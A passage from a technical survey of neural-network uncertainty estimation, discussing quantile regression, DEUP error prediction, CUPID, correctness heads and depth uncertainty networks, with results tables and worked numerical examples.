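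| Certificates without the orthonormality term | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Orthonormal certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Dropout ensemble, mutual information | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The certificates matched the dropout ensemble on average and beat the softmax on three of four datasets. The orthonormality term accounts for 0.03 to 0.05 of the AUROC. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find directions of high and low variance, did badly, which is odd if certificates are essentially the low-variance components. But that description assumes squared error, and Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz recommend training the certificates with the same loss as the network, which is not squared error for classification. The description therefore probably does not apply to the version that did well.

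### Simultaneous quantile regression

Certificates measure only epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty in regression, the same paper proposes simultaneous quantile regression, which learns the whole distribution of the target without assuming that it is Gaussian. The $\tau$ quantile is the value that the target stays below with probability $\tau$. A network learns it by minimising the pinball loss:

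$$\ell_\tau(y,\hat y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y \\ (1-\tau)(\hat y-y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For $\tau = 0.9$ and a true value of 10, predicting 8 gives a loss of 1.8 and predicting 12 gives a loss of 0.2, so training favors high predictions. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $\hat y$ is $F(\hat y) - \tau$, where $F(\hat y)$ is the probability that the target is at most $\hat y$. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the $\tau$ quantile.

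Earlier methods often trained a separate model for each quantile, so the predicted 80% quantile could be higher than the 90% one. Simultaneous quantile regression trains a single network that takes the quantile level $\tau$ as an extra input, drawing a new random $\tau$ for every training example. After training, the difference between the outputs at $\tau = 0.975$ and $\tau = 0.025$ gives the width of a 95% prediction interval. This takes two evaluations, but if only the last layer uses $\tau$, the rest of the network runs once.

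Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested eight small regression datasets, and only their method and a mean-variance network produced well-calibrated intervals on all eight. Monte Carlo dropout did so on four. Their method's intervals were narrower than the mean-variance network's on five datasets, equally wide on one and wider on two. On the Boston housing data, their intervals were 0.36 wide, against 0.55 for the mean-variance network, but contained only 92% of the true values, against 94%. The gains over a simple Gaussian output are modest on these data, and the method's main benefit is for noise that is skewed or has several peaks.

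Like the Gaussian likelihood, the pinball loss needs a separate epistemic score for inputs far from the training data. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz leave open how to combine the interval width with the certificate score, because the two have different units.

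## Predicting the model's own error: DEUP

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second model to predict the first model's loss on an input, then subtracts the part of that loss that comes from noise. Methods based on distances, variances or densities instead measure how unfamiliar an input is, and assume that a network errs more on unfamiliar inputs.

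### Errors that all the models share

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Gaussian processes derive epistemic uncertainty from the spread among predictions that fit the data. That spread does not measure error shared by all the predictions. Suppose the true mean at some input is 5.0 and an ensemble's members predict 5.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their variance is 0.01, but the squared error of their average is 0.49.

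Errors like this arise when the model class cannot represent the true function, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. This is called misspecification. Neural networks can represent almost any function in principle, but Lahlou and colleagues argue that regularisation, limited training time and the tendencies of gradient descent restrict the functions they learn. All the members of an ensemble can then fail in the same way.

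They illustrate this with a Gaussian process fitted to points at the two ends of an interval. In the gap between them, the true function lay far outside the model's uncertainty band. When they added five points in the gap and refitted the Gaussian process, it had almost no uncertainty anywhere, and its variance did not reflect how wrong the earlier model had been there. DEUP instead used held-out points to learn how the earlier model's variance related to its squared error, and it gave much larger uncertainty estimates in the gap.

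### Excess risk

To count shared errors, Lahlou and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty through the loss. The pointwise risk of a predictor $f$ at an input $x$ is its expected loss over the possible labels there:

$$R(f,x) = E_{y\mid x}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big]$$

The Bayes predictor $f^*$ has the lowest possible risk at every input. Its remaining risk, $A(x) = R(f^*,x)$, is the aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk is the difference:

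$$ER(f,x) = R(f,x) - A(x)$$

For squared error, the risk is $\sigma^2(x) + (f(x)-\mu(x))^2$, where $\mu(x)$ is the true mean and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the noise variance, so the excess risk is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. For the log loss in classification, the excess risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the predicted ones.

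Excess risk includes the error from having too little data and the error from misspecification. Whether misspecification error counts as epistemic uncertainty is debatable, because no amount of data lets a straight line fit a curve. Lahlou and colleagues reply that the range of functions a neural network can effectively learn depends on its training data, so new examples in a badly fitted region can reduce this error too.

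Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object to the definition for another reason. A predictor may be right by chance in a region without data, and its excess risk there is then zero even though the data gave no evidence that it was right. They therefore average the excess risk over all the functions that remain plausible given the data. If the prediction is 2 and the plausible true values are 0, 2 and 4, equally likely, their measure is $(4+0+4)/3 \approx 2.7$, whereas the excess risk is 0 if the true value is 2. The objection applies more to the definition than to DEUP as an estimator, since an error predictor without data in that region cannot detect that the prediction is right either.

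### Subtracting the noise

DEUP estimates the excess risk as

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the second model's prediction of the loss and $a(x)$ is an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. If the predicted squared error is 0.9 and the noise variance is 0.4, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5.

DEUP subtracts a noise estimate from the predicted error, so any mistake in the noise estimate shifts the excess risk by the same amount. If the predicted error is 0.9, a noise estimate of 0.4 gives an excess risk of 0.5. An estimate of 0.1 gives 0.8, and an estimate of 1.1 gives −0.2, which is impossible for an excess risk. The problem is worst where noise makes up most of the error. If the predicted error is 0.42 and the true noise variance is 0.40, overestimating the noise by 10% turns an excess risk of 0.02 into −0.02.

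For processes without noise, such as deterministic simulations, $a(x)$ is zero. When the same input can be measured repeatedly, the variance of the measurements estimates the noise. With two measurements, the variance is half their squared difference, so results of 3.0 and 4.0 give 0.5. A model trained on these estimates can predict the noise at new inputs.

When neither approach is possible, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)$ to zero and use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate of excess risk. This can reverse the order of two inputs if the noise varies. Suppose one input has a predicted loss of 0.9 and noise of 0.4, and another has 1.0 and 0.9. Their excess risks are 0.5 and 0.1, but without the subtraction the second looks more uncertain. Subtracting a constant noise estimate doesn't fix this, because it leaves the order of the predicted losses unchanged.

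Noise also makes the error predictor harder to train. In the example with an excess risk of 0.5 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.4, a single squared error averages 0.9 but has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the error predictor has to average over many similar inputs to recover the 0.9. In their test with noisy data, Lahlou and colleagues needed extra held-out points, and some uncertainty estimates still came out negative. They recommend clipping these. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), which adapts DEUP to ranking stocks by predicting the error in each stock's rank, replaces negative values with zero.

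### Training on a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, DEUP computes the main model's loss on held-out examples and trains the error predictor to predict that loss from the input, using squared error. The examples must be held out because the main model's losses on its own training set are too small, and an error predictor trained on them would underestimate the error on new inputs.

If no examples can be spared, DEUP uses a form of cross-validation. It splits the training data into parts, trains a temporary copy of the main model on all but one part, records the copy's losses on the remaining part, and repeats this for other splits. The final main model can then train on all the data.

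### Training while data keep arriving

Lahlou and colleagues consider DEUP most useful in interactive settings, where the learner chooses which example to label next. These settings supply held-out errors for free, because the model has not yet trained on the newest example. Each round has the following steps:

1. Fit the main model to the data collected so far.
2. Fit the error predictor to the losses recorded so far.
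3. Choose a new input, using the prediction and its estimated uncertainty.
4. Obtain the label and record the current main model's loss on it.
5. Add the example to the main model's training data.

The recorded losses soon become outdated. A model may have a loss of 0.9 on a new example and 0.05 after training on it, so an error predictor that sees only the input $x$ would keep predicting 0.9 there. DEUP therefore describes each input relative to the dataset at the time. If $\phi_{i-1}(x_i)$ is that description for the $i$-th example and $h_{i-1}$ is the main model trained on the earlier ones, the error predictor learns from

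$$\big\{\big(\phi_{i-1}(x_i),\; \ell(y_i, h_{i-1}(x_i))\big)\big\}$$

The description given to the error predictor can include the input itself, an estimate of the training data's density around it, a variance from a model such as a Gaussian process, and a bit that records whether the input is in the training set. The predictor then learns to associate a loss of 0.9 with low density and high variance. Once the example joins the training set, the density there rises and the variance falls, so the predicted error can fall too.

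### How independent is DEUP?

Two of these four inputs are themselves uncertainty estimates. In the image experiments, the density comes from a separate density model and the variance from DUE, the Gaussian process method described earlier. The ablation below, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, shows how much each contributes. The score is the rank correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the classifier's actual loss on house-number photographs from SVHN.

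| Inputs to the error predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.352 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 |
| Density and seen bit | 0.403 |
| Variance and seen bit | 0.401 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 |
| Density, variance and seen bit | 0.426 |

Without an error predictor, the DUE variance reaches a correlation of 0.378 and the density 0.305. Training an error predictor on these two scores adds about 0.05 to the better one. A predictor given only the image does worse than the DUE variance, and adding the image to the density and variance lowers the correlation. On images, DEUP is better described as a way to combine and recalibrate other methods' scores than as an alternative to them.

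The extra models also take computation. On CIFAR-10, Lahlou and colleagues fit a classifier, a density model and a DUE model on each of five splits and then again on the full dataset, which makes 18 fits before they train the error predictor. They put the training computation at about that of an ensemble of five networks. All four models have to run at test time, so DEUP is a single-model method only in the sense that one model makes the prediction.

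### Optimisation and exploration

In sequential optimisation, the learner searches for the maximum of an unknown function using as few evaluations as possible. A common rule, expected improvement, picks the input with the largest expected gain over the best value so far. This gain depends heavily on the scale of the uncertainty, so a model that underestimates its uncertainty will hardly explore. For example, if the best value so far is 1.0 and the model predicts 0.8 at a candidate, the expected improvement is about 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and about 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

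Lahlou and colleagues first tested DEUP on maximizing a one-dimensional function with many local maxima, starting from six points and averaging over five runs. DEUP used a neural network as the main model and a Gaussian process to predict its error from $x$ and the variance of another Gaussian process. It found the global maximum within the 50 steps allowed. An ordinary Gaussian process needed more than 50 steps on average and did worse than random search, while dropout and an ensemble of three networks got stuck early. On a two-dimensional test function, DEUP was again the only method that consistently found the maximum within 56 evaluations.

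The third test used the Ackley function, which also has many local maxima, in ten dimensions. A Gaussian process was now the main model, and its variance was the error predictor's only input because including $x$ led to overfitting. DEUP found the global maximum in all three runs, while the plain Gaussian process got stuck. DEUP was also combined with TuRBO, a strong optimiser that fits several local Gaussian processes. With a budget of 120 evaluations, the combination beat plain TuRBO, by a wider margin in higher dimensions. Here DEUP only converts one variance into another, so the gain probably comes mostly from correcting the variance's scale. The test functions are artificial and noise-free, and there were few runs.

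The reinforcement learning experiment is a proof of concept on CartPole, in which an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agent estimates the future reward of each action and updates the estimate as rewards arrive. DEUP predicted the squared size of these updates from the density of the states visited so far, and the agent added this prediction to each action's estimated reward as a bonus. Over five runs, it learned faster than agents that explored by random actions, dropout or an ensemble-like method called Bootstrapped DQN. Since density was the only input, the bonus encouraged visits to rare states, by an amount learned from the size of past updates.

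### Ranking shifted images

For the image test, Lahlou and colleagues obtained errors on unfamiliar inputs without outside data by training each temporary classifier on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other two as unfamiliar. Like DUQ, the classifier treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss is therefore well defined even for an image from none of the ten classes, such as a house number, because the correct answer to every question is "no."

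| Method | Rank correlation with loss on SVHN | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranks the losses best but only matches the ensemble at detection. Rank correlation is also a questionable measure here. Every SVHN image has the same correct answer, so its loss, $-\sum_k \log(1-\hat p_k)$, depends only on the classifier's output probabilities $\hat p_k$. This formula would rank the SVHN losses perfectly but fail as a detector, because it also gives a high score to any ordinary image that the classifier recognises with confidence.

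A second test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images avoids this problem, because those images keep their true labels. On every kind of corruption, DEUP's uncertainty correlated better with the classifier's loss than any competing score did.

### Drug combinations

In the most realistic experiment, models predict how well pairs of cancer drugs work together on one cell line, using 1,385 measured combinations. Lahlou and colleagues trained DEUP's mean on one half of the training data and its error estimate on both halves, so that the error estimate learned from errors on unseen pairs. The table shows the correlation between each method's uncertainty and the absolute error, and how often the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. For Gaussian errors, this should happen 68% of the time.

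| Method | Correlation with error | Share within one standard deviation | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 11% | 3.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.30 | 11% | 3.4 |
| DUE | 0.12 | 15% | 3.5 |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 36% | 13.1 |

DEUP was clearly the best of the four, but its intervals were still far too narrow. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals would have to be about twice as wide to reach 68% coverage. The comparison with dropout and the ensemble is also uneven. Both were trained on squared error alone, so their intervals reflect only disagreement among their predictions, whereas DEUP's estimate includes measurement noise, which Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract.

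### Can the error predictor be trusted on unfamiliar inputs?

The error predictor is itself a learned model, so it may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the main model. If it is trained only on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, it gets no training on unfamiliar inputs, and its predicted error won't necessarily rise on them.

Lahlou and colleagues reply that the error predictor does not need to generalise over raw inputs if it learns how error depends on density and variance. Low density means much the same for an image of a house number as for an image from a held-out class. The ablation supports this, since density and variance worked better as inputs than the image did. But DEUP then depends on those two estimates, so if feature collapse gives an unfamiliar image ordinary values for both, the error predictor will treat it as ordinary.

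They give the same reply to Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), who prove in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that minimising certain losses does not teach a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. But the proofs concern networks that output a distribution over probability distributions. Such a network has no true answer to learn from, whereas DEUP learns from observable losses. Bengs and colleagues mention DEUP separately, as a kind of meta-learner, so the theorem does not settle the question of generalisation.

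DEUP did poorly in an independent test by Wizgall and colleagues, who combined real inputs from 13 tabular datasets with simulated targets so that they knew the true uncertainty. It was one of the two worst of 17 methods at ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty. When trained on white wines and tested on red ones, it reached an AUROC of 0.590, while a simple Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982. Wizgall and colleagues used the fixed-dataset procedure with a constant noise estimate, which, as shown above, cannot remove varying noise from the ranking, and the noise varied in three of their four settings. The test conditions therefore put DEUP at a disadvantage, but anyone with one ordinary dataset and no repeated measurements would have to use it the same way.

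No fixed error predictor can detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) examines this problem in stock ranking, where the same input can relate to the outcome differently in a crisis. The error predictor learns the average error across market conditions. If the error for some input is 0.1 in calm markets, which make up 90% of the data, and 0.9 in a crisis, the predicted error is 0.18 in both. Density doesn't help, because the inputs look ordinary even in a crisis.

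### When a model's loss is predictable

A classifier's predicted probabilities already imply an estimate of its own loss. If it gives a probability $p$ to one of two classes, the implied expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a separate loss predictor can improve on this estimate only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of inputs, and that any sizeable miscalibration of this kind makes an improvement possible.

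Suppose a classifier predicts 0.7 for everyone, while the true probability is 0.9 in one half of the population and 0.5 in the other. It is calibrated on average, and its predictions imply an expected squared loss of 0.21 for everyone. The actual expected loss is 0.13 in the first half and 0.29 in the second. A loss predictor that can distinguish the halves would learn this difference. But anyone with that information could also correct the classifier to predict 0.9 and 0.5, after which the loss predictor has no advantage.

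Gollakota and colleagues checked this on two banking datasets. Loss predictors had a clear advantage over naive Bayes and support vector machines, which are often poorly calibrated, but almost none over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. The researchers expect loss predictors to remain useful when they have information the main model lacked, such as a doctor's notes alongside an X-ray. The theorem assumes the data come from one distribution, so it does not rule out DEUP's gains on shifted images.

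### CUPID: an add-on for finished networks

*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) attaches a small module to a trained network without changing the network's weights. The module takes the features $m$ from one layer and outputs an altered version $m'$ and a variance. The rest of the network processes both $m$ and $m'$, giving the original prediction $\hat y$ and an altered one $\hat y'$.

CUPID uses the variance as its aleatoric score. The module learns the variance as a mean-variance network does, by fitting a Gaussian likelihood to the errors of $\hat y'$ on labelled data. In DEUP's terms, the variance predicts the total error, because it does not separate noise from the frozen network's systematic errors.

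The epistemic score is not a predicted error. During training, the module tries to change the features as much as possible while leaving the prediction the same, by minimising

$$\lVert \hat y - \hat y'\rVert_1 - \lambda\,\lVert m - m'\rVert_1$$

On familiar inputs, the module learns which changes to the features are harmless. On unfamiliar inputs, similar changes may alter the prediction, so the score is $\lVert \hat y - \hat y'\rVert_1$. To a first approximation, the score is large when the output is sensitive to the features, when the module changes them a lot, or both.

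Xu and Fan tested it on medical images. The first two rows of the table show the AUROC for detecting the network's mistakes, and the other rows show it for detecting images from outside the glaucoma dataset used to train the network.

| Task | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score | Monte Carlo dropout | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, glaucoma | 0.870 | 0.769 | 0.768 | 0.829 |
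| Mistakes, skin lesions | 0.769 | 0.855 | 0.829 | 0.846 |
| Other glaucoma images (PAPILA) | 0.379 | 0.877 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Other glaucoma images (ACRIMA) | 0.717 | 0.978 | 0.869 | 0.941 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.983 | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.978 |

In each row, one of the two scores beats every competitor, but the better score varies by row, and a user would not know in advance which to use. On PAPILA, the aleatoric score is worse than chance. Xu and Fan interpret the pattern as showing which kind of uncertainty dominates in each dataset, but they made this interpretation after seeing the results. They did not include a deep ensemble, so the table shows only that CUPID is competitive with methods that need less compute than an ensemble.

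### Predicting whether an answer is right

The same principle applies when the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. A small classifier, or head, can use a network's internal features to predict whether the network's answer is right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends the result of Gollakota and colleagues to this case. A correctness head improves on the model's stated confidence only if that confidence is miscalibrated for some group of inputs that the head can identify.

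A correctness head on a language model's hidden states, the internal features it computes for each token, would take less computation than generating several answers and comparing them. But comparing answers is a strong competitor. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 uncertainty methods on language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two methods that measure agreement among sampled answers did best overall, although the results varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

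## Several predictions from one network: depth uncertainty and shared weights

Methods based on distances, densities or error predictors use a single prediction per input. Other methods get several predictions from one network and measure how much they disagree, as a deep ensemble does with separate networks. This works only if the predictions still differ on unfamiliar inputs when they are computed with mostly the same weights.

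### A prediction at every depth

Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, take the predictions from different layers. A depth uncertainty network (DUN) has an input block $f_0$, a series of intermediate blocks $f_1, \dots, f_D$ and an output block $f_{D+1}$. An ordinary network applies the output block only to the last activations. A DUN applies it to the activations at every depth:

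$$a_0 = f_0(x), \qquad a_i = f_i(a_{i-1}), \qquad \hat y_i = f_{D+1}(a_i)$$

The prediction $\hat y_i$ is the output of a network that stops after $i$ intermediate blocks. Computing the deepest prediction requires all the shallower activations, so a single pass gives $D+1$ predictions. The extra work is running the output block once per depth.

In a simple fully connected network, the change takes about eight lines of code. Image networks need a little more code because their early layers have fewer channels than the output block requires. For ResNet-50, Antorán and colleagues added small convolutions to adjust the number of channels, which increased the parameter count by about 12%, from 23.5 million to 26.3 million. Their ResNet-50 predicts from 13 depths, and its last three residual blocks are part of the shared output block.

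### Exact inference over depth

The method treats the right depth $d$ as unknown. It starts from a prior probability $\beta_i$ for each depth, uniform in the experiments, and updates it with the training data:

$$p(d=i \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \beta_i \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, d=i)$$

Depths that fit the data badly get little probability. The first few layers of an image classifier usually predict poorly, so their predictions add almost nothing to the final one, and the layers serve only to extract features for later layers.

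Training the weights to maximise the likelihood of the data averaged over depths fails in practice. The gradient for each depth is proportional to that depth's current probability, so whichever depth fits best at the start learns fastest, fits even better and soon has all the probability. On small regression datasets, this depth varied with the random initialisation and was most often zero, which means a network with no hidden layers.

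Antorán and colleagues therefore learn a separate set of depth probabilities $\alpha_i$ together with the weights, by maximising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=0}^{D} \alpha_i \log p(y_n \mid x_n, d=i) \;-\; \sum_{i=0}^{D}\alpha_i\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i}$$

The first term rewards each depth for fitting the data, in proportion to its $\alpha_i$, and the second keeps the $\alpha_i$ near the prior. The $\alpha_i$ change more slowly than the weights, which gives several depths time to become useful. In a test on FashionMNIST, several depths remained useful after ten more epochs on the original objective, so the problem with that objective is that training tends to get stuck early.

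Bayesian neural networks usually have to approximate both the posterior and the sum over possible models. With depth uncertainty, the sum has only $D+1$ terms, all computed in one forward pass. The training objective is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly the divergence between the $\alpha_i$ and the true posterior over depth. Both distributions are categorical, so this divergence can reach zero, and at the optimum the $\alpha_i$ equal the posterior.

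A DUN's posterior over depth is exact, but only for one setting of the weights. It does not account for the many other settings that would fit the data equally well, which are the source of an ensemble's diversity.

### A worked example

Suppose a DUN has three depths with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and they predict 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2 for some input. The prediction is the weighted mean, $0.2 + 0.42 + 0.6 = 1.22$. The epistemic part of the variance is

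$$0.2(1.0)^2 + 0.3(1.4)^2 + 0.5(1.2)^2 - 1.22^2 = 1.508 - 1.488 \approx 0.02$$

The aleatoric part is a single noise variance that the network learns for all inputs. If it is 0.09, the total is 0.11. At an unfamiliar input where the depths predict 1.0, 3.0 and −0.5, the epistemic part rises to 2.3.

The depth probabilities are the same for every input, so they limit the uncertainty everywhere. With probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the same three predictions of 1.0, 3.0 and −0.5 give an epistemic variance of only 0.14. A large dataset tends to produce such lopsided probabilities because the likelihood multiplies over examples. If one depth's log-likelihood is higher by an average of 0.01 per example, the odds favour that depth by 2.7 to 1 after 100 examples and about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000. Antorán and colleagues accept that one might expect a single depth to receive nearly all the probability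 on large datasets, but they argue that modern networks have enough spare capacity for several depths to fit almost equally well.

### Regression results

The main regression test used nine small tabular datasets, with each method's settings tuned separately. By log-likelihood, the DUN beat an ensemble of five on four datasets and lost on five. Against Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, the DUN won on three and lost on six. The ensemble had the lower average error on seven of the nine.

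The DUN did better on tail calibration, which compares how often the true value falls in the top or bottom tenth of the predicted distribution with the expected 10%. Its error was lower than the ensemble's on eight datasets and tied on the ninth, and it was lower than dropout's on five.

A larger test trained on two million flight records and predicted the delays of later flights.

| Method | Log-likelihood | Average error | Tail calibration error | Relative prediction time |
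|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −4.97 | 34.61 | 0.084 | 1 |
| DUN | −4.95 | 34.69 | 0.087 | 13 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −4.95 | 34.28 | 0.096 | 8 |
| Ensemble of five | −4.95 | 34.32 | 0.090 | 16 |

The four methods are nearly indistinguishable, and the ordinary network has the best tail calibration. The DUN is also slow here. Its uncertainty improves with the number of layers, so the automatic tuning chose a much deeper network than the ordinary one, which cancelled most of the time saved by using a single pass.

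### Image results

The image experiments used the same ResNet-50 for every method. The last row of the table gives the results of a control, the average of 13 separately trained networks, one for each depth that the DUN uses. It shows what the same range of depths can achieve without shared weights. The AUROC column measures how well each method separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 NLL | AUROC |
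|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.1% | 0.234 | 23.4% | 1.155 | 0.89 |
| DUN | 5.6% | 0.240 | 24.6% | 1.182 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.1% | 0.211 | 23.3% | 1.057 | 0.90 |
| Ensemble of five | 4.2% | 0.145 | 20.4% | 0.821 | 0.93 |
| 13 separate networks | 4.4% | 0.143 | 21.0% | 0.796 | 0.91 |

On clean images, the DUN was slightly worse than an ordinary network on every measure in the table, while the 13 separate networks did about as well as the ensemble. Networks of different depths can therefore be usefully diverse, but most of the benefit vanished when the depths shared weights.

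The low AUROC can be partly corrected. The learned $\alpha_i$ left some probability on shallow depths, whose predictions got worse when batch normalisation switched from training to test mode. This made the DUN underconfident on ordinary images, so they were hard to tell apart from unfamiliar ones. Recomputing the exact posterior with one more pass through the training data raised the AUROC to 0.90, matching dropout.

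DUNs did better on corrupted images, where Antorán and colleagues found them the most robust of the methods that train a single network. At the strongest corruption of CIFAR-10, a DUN's log-likelihood matched that of an ensemble with about 1.8 members. A DUN's prediction took 1.02 times as long as an ordinary forward pass. Antorán and colleagues report that a DUN is ten times faster than an ensemble of five, but that figure includes the time to load each member's weights. Without loading, it would be about five times faster.

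The method failed on ImageNet, where all the probability went to a single depth and the DUN did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. Antorán and colleagues trained only one model per method, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They suspect that ResNet-50 has too little spare capacity to fit such a complex dataset at several depths, and suggest using a wider or deeper network.

### Do the depths disagree where data are missing?

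The training objective rewards every depth for fitting the data. It does nothing to make the depths differ elsewhere. In a residual network with a linear output layer $w$, the predictions at neighbouring depths differ by

$$\hat y_i - \hat y_{i-1} = w^\top g_i(a_{i-1})$$

where $g_i$ is the change that block $i$ makes to the activations. Disagreement at an unfamiliar input therefore depends on what the later blocks happen to compute there. Feature collapse in the early layers can remove it altogether, because every later depth then gives the same answer as it would for a familiar input.

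In one-dimensional experiments, the predictions at different depths diverged where data were missing. A DUN with 15 layers gave wide error bars in the gaps between clusters of points, much like an ensemble, but one with five layers gave noticeably narrower ones. On a two-dimensional dataset, neither the DUN nor the ensemble was noticeably more uncertain between the clusters. Close to the training data, an ensemble's members still differed slightly, and averaging their predictions improved accuracy. A DUN's predictions at different depths differed mostly away from the data, which explains why its accuracy stays close to that of a single model.

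The most direct test on real data is to remove a middle range of one input variable from the training set and test on the removed part. The DUN had a better log-likelihood than an ordinary network on eight of the same nine tabular datasets, so the disagreement carries information about missing data. The ensemble was better than the DUN on six, worse on two and tied on one. On a ship propulsion dataset, the average log-likelihood was −4.6 for the ensemble, −16 for the DUN, −60 for the ordinary network and −524 for dropout.

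Antorán and colleagues also tried to force the blocks to differ by using priors that rule out weights near zero. They hoped each block would then have to change the prediction noticeably, but training became unstable and results were poor.

### Active learning

A DUN can adjust its complexity to the amount of data, which should help when the dataset starts small and grows. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* on 14 regression datasets and MNIST, repeating each experiment 40 times. They chose new examples mostly by the mutual information between the prediction and the depth, which a DUN can compute exactly. As the labelled set grew, the depth probabilities shifted towards deeper networks.

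The DUN outperformed the other Bayesian networks, including Monte Carlo dropout, on 10 of the 15 datasets, and it overfitted less than dropout on the datasets where it won. But its lead tended to grow as labels accumulated, whereas protection against overfitting should matter most when there are few labels. Murray and colleagues suggest that better uncertainty estimates may matter more later, when the remaining candidates are harder to tell apart. They did not compare DUNs with an ensemble.

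The same group then tried to correct a known side effect of active learning. A learner that selects difficult examples trains on an unrepresentative sample, so its training loss no longer estimates the loss on typical data. An earlier correction by Farquhar and colleagues gives an example less weight the more likely the learner was to select it. If the learner picks 10 examples from a pool of 100 and has a 5% chance of picking the first one, that example gets a weight of 0.27. If the chance is 0.2%, the weight is 4.6.

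Farquhar and colleagues found that this correction helped linear regression but not neural networks. They argued that overfitting makes the training loss too low, selecting difficult examples makes it too high, and the two errors partly cancel in flexible models. If so, a model that overfits little should benefit from the correction. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the nine tabular datasets. The correction removed the bias from the estimated loss but did not change the DUN's test results.

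The paper proposes that added variance cancels the benefit of removing the bias, because a few examples with large weights can dominate training. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate this effect. It is also unclear whether DUNs met the condition for the correction to help, since the paper describes their overfitting bias as larger than the sampling bias in one passage and much smaller in another.

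### Layers that learn separately

Predictions from different depths may be nearly identical if all the depths train on the same target through the same weights. *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer a different version of the task. It builds on the forward-forward algorithm, which trains every layer with its own local loss and passes no error signal back from later layers.

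Each hidden layer divides the range of the target into equal bins and assigns a group of units to each bin. A softmax over the groups' activity gives a probability for every bin, and the layer's prediction $\mu_\ell$ is the average of the bin midpoints, weighted by these probabilities. The first layer uses 16 bins, the second 32 and the third 64, so the layers learn from coarse to fine. A final linear layer reads the groups of all three and predicts the target directly. The overall prediction $\hat y$ is a weighted average of the four, and the uncertainty score is their weighted variance:

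$$U(x) = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,(\mu_\ell - \hat y)^2$$

This is the same formula as a DUN's epistemic variance, except that the weights are equal by default and do not come from a posterior.

Giving the layers different tasks keeps their representations more distinct. On one synthetic problem, the average similarity between layers was 0.98 (1 means that two layers represent the data identically) when every layer learned to predict the target by squared error. With the coarse-to-fine bins it was 0.71, about the same as in a network trained by ordinary backpropagation.

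Disagreement still does not measure error directly. The squared error of the combined prediction, a weighted average, equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. In the worked example, if the true value is 1.5, the members' average squared error is 0.098, their disagreement is 0.020 and the combined prediction's squared error is 0.078. The score is useful only if the members' errors grow faster than their disagreement.

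Liu, Liang and colleagues checked this on four synthetic functions, two of which (MT-A and MT-B) have several outputs. The table shows the rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the absolute error.

| Task | Layer disagreement | Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | Snapshot ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sin-Cos | 0.498 | 0.247 | 0.230 |
| Exp-Trig-Poly | 0.286 | 0.268 | 0.254 |
| MT-A | 0.742 | 0.438 | 0.379 |
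| MT-B | 0.834 | 0.377 | 0.344 |

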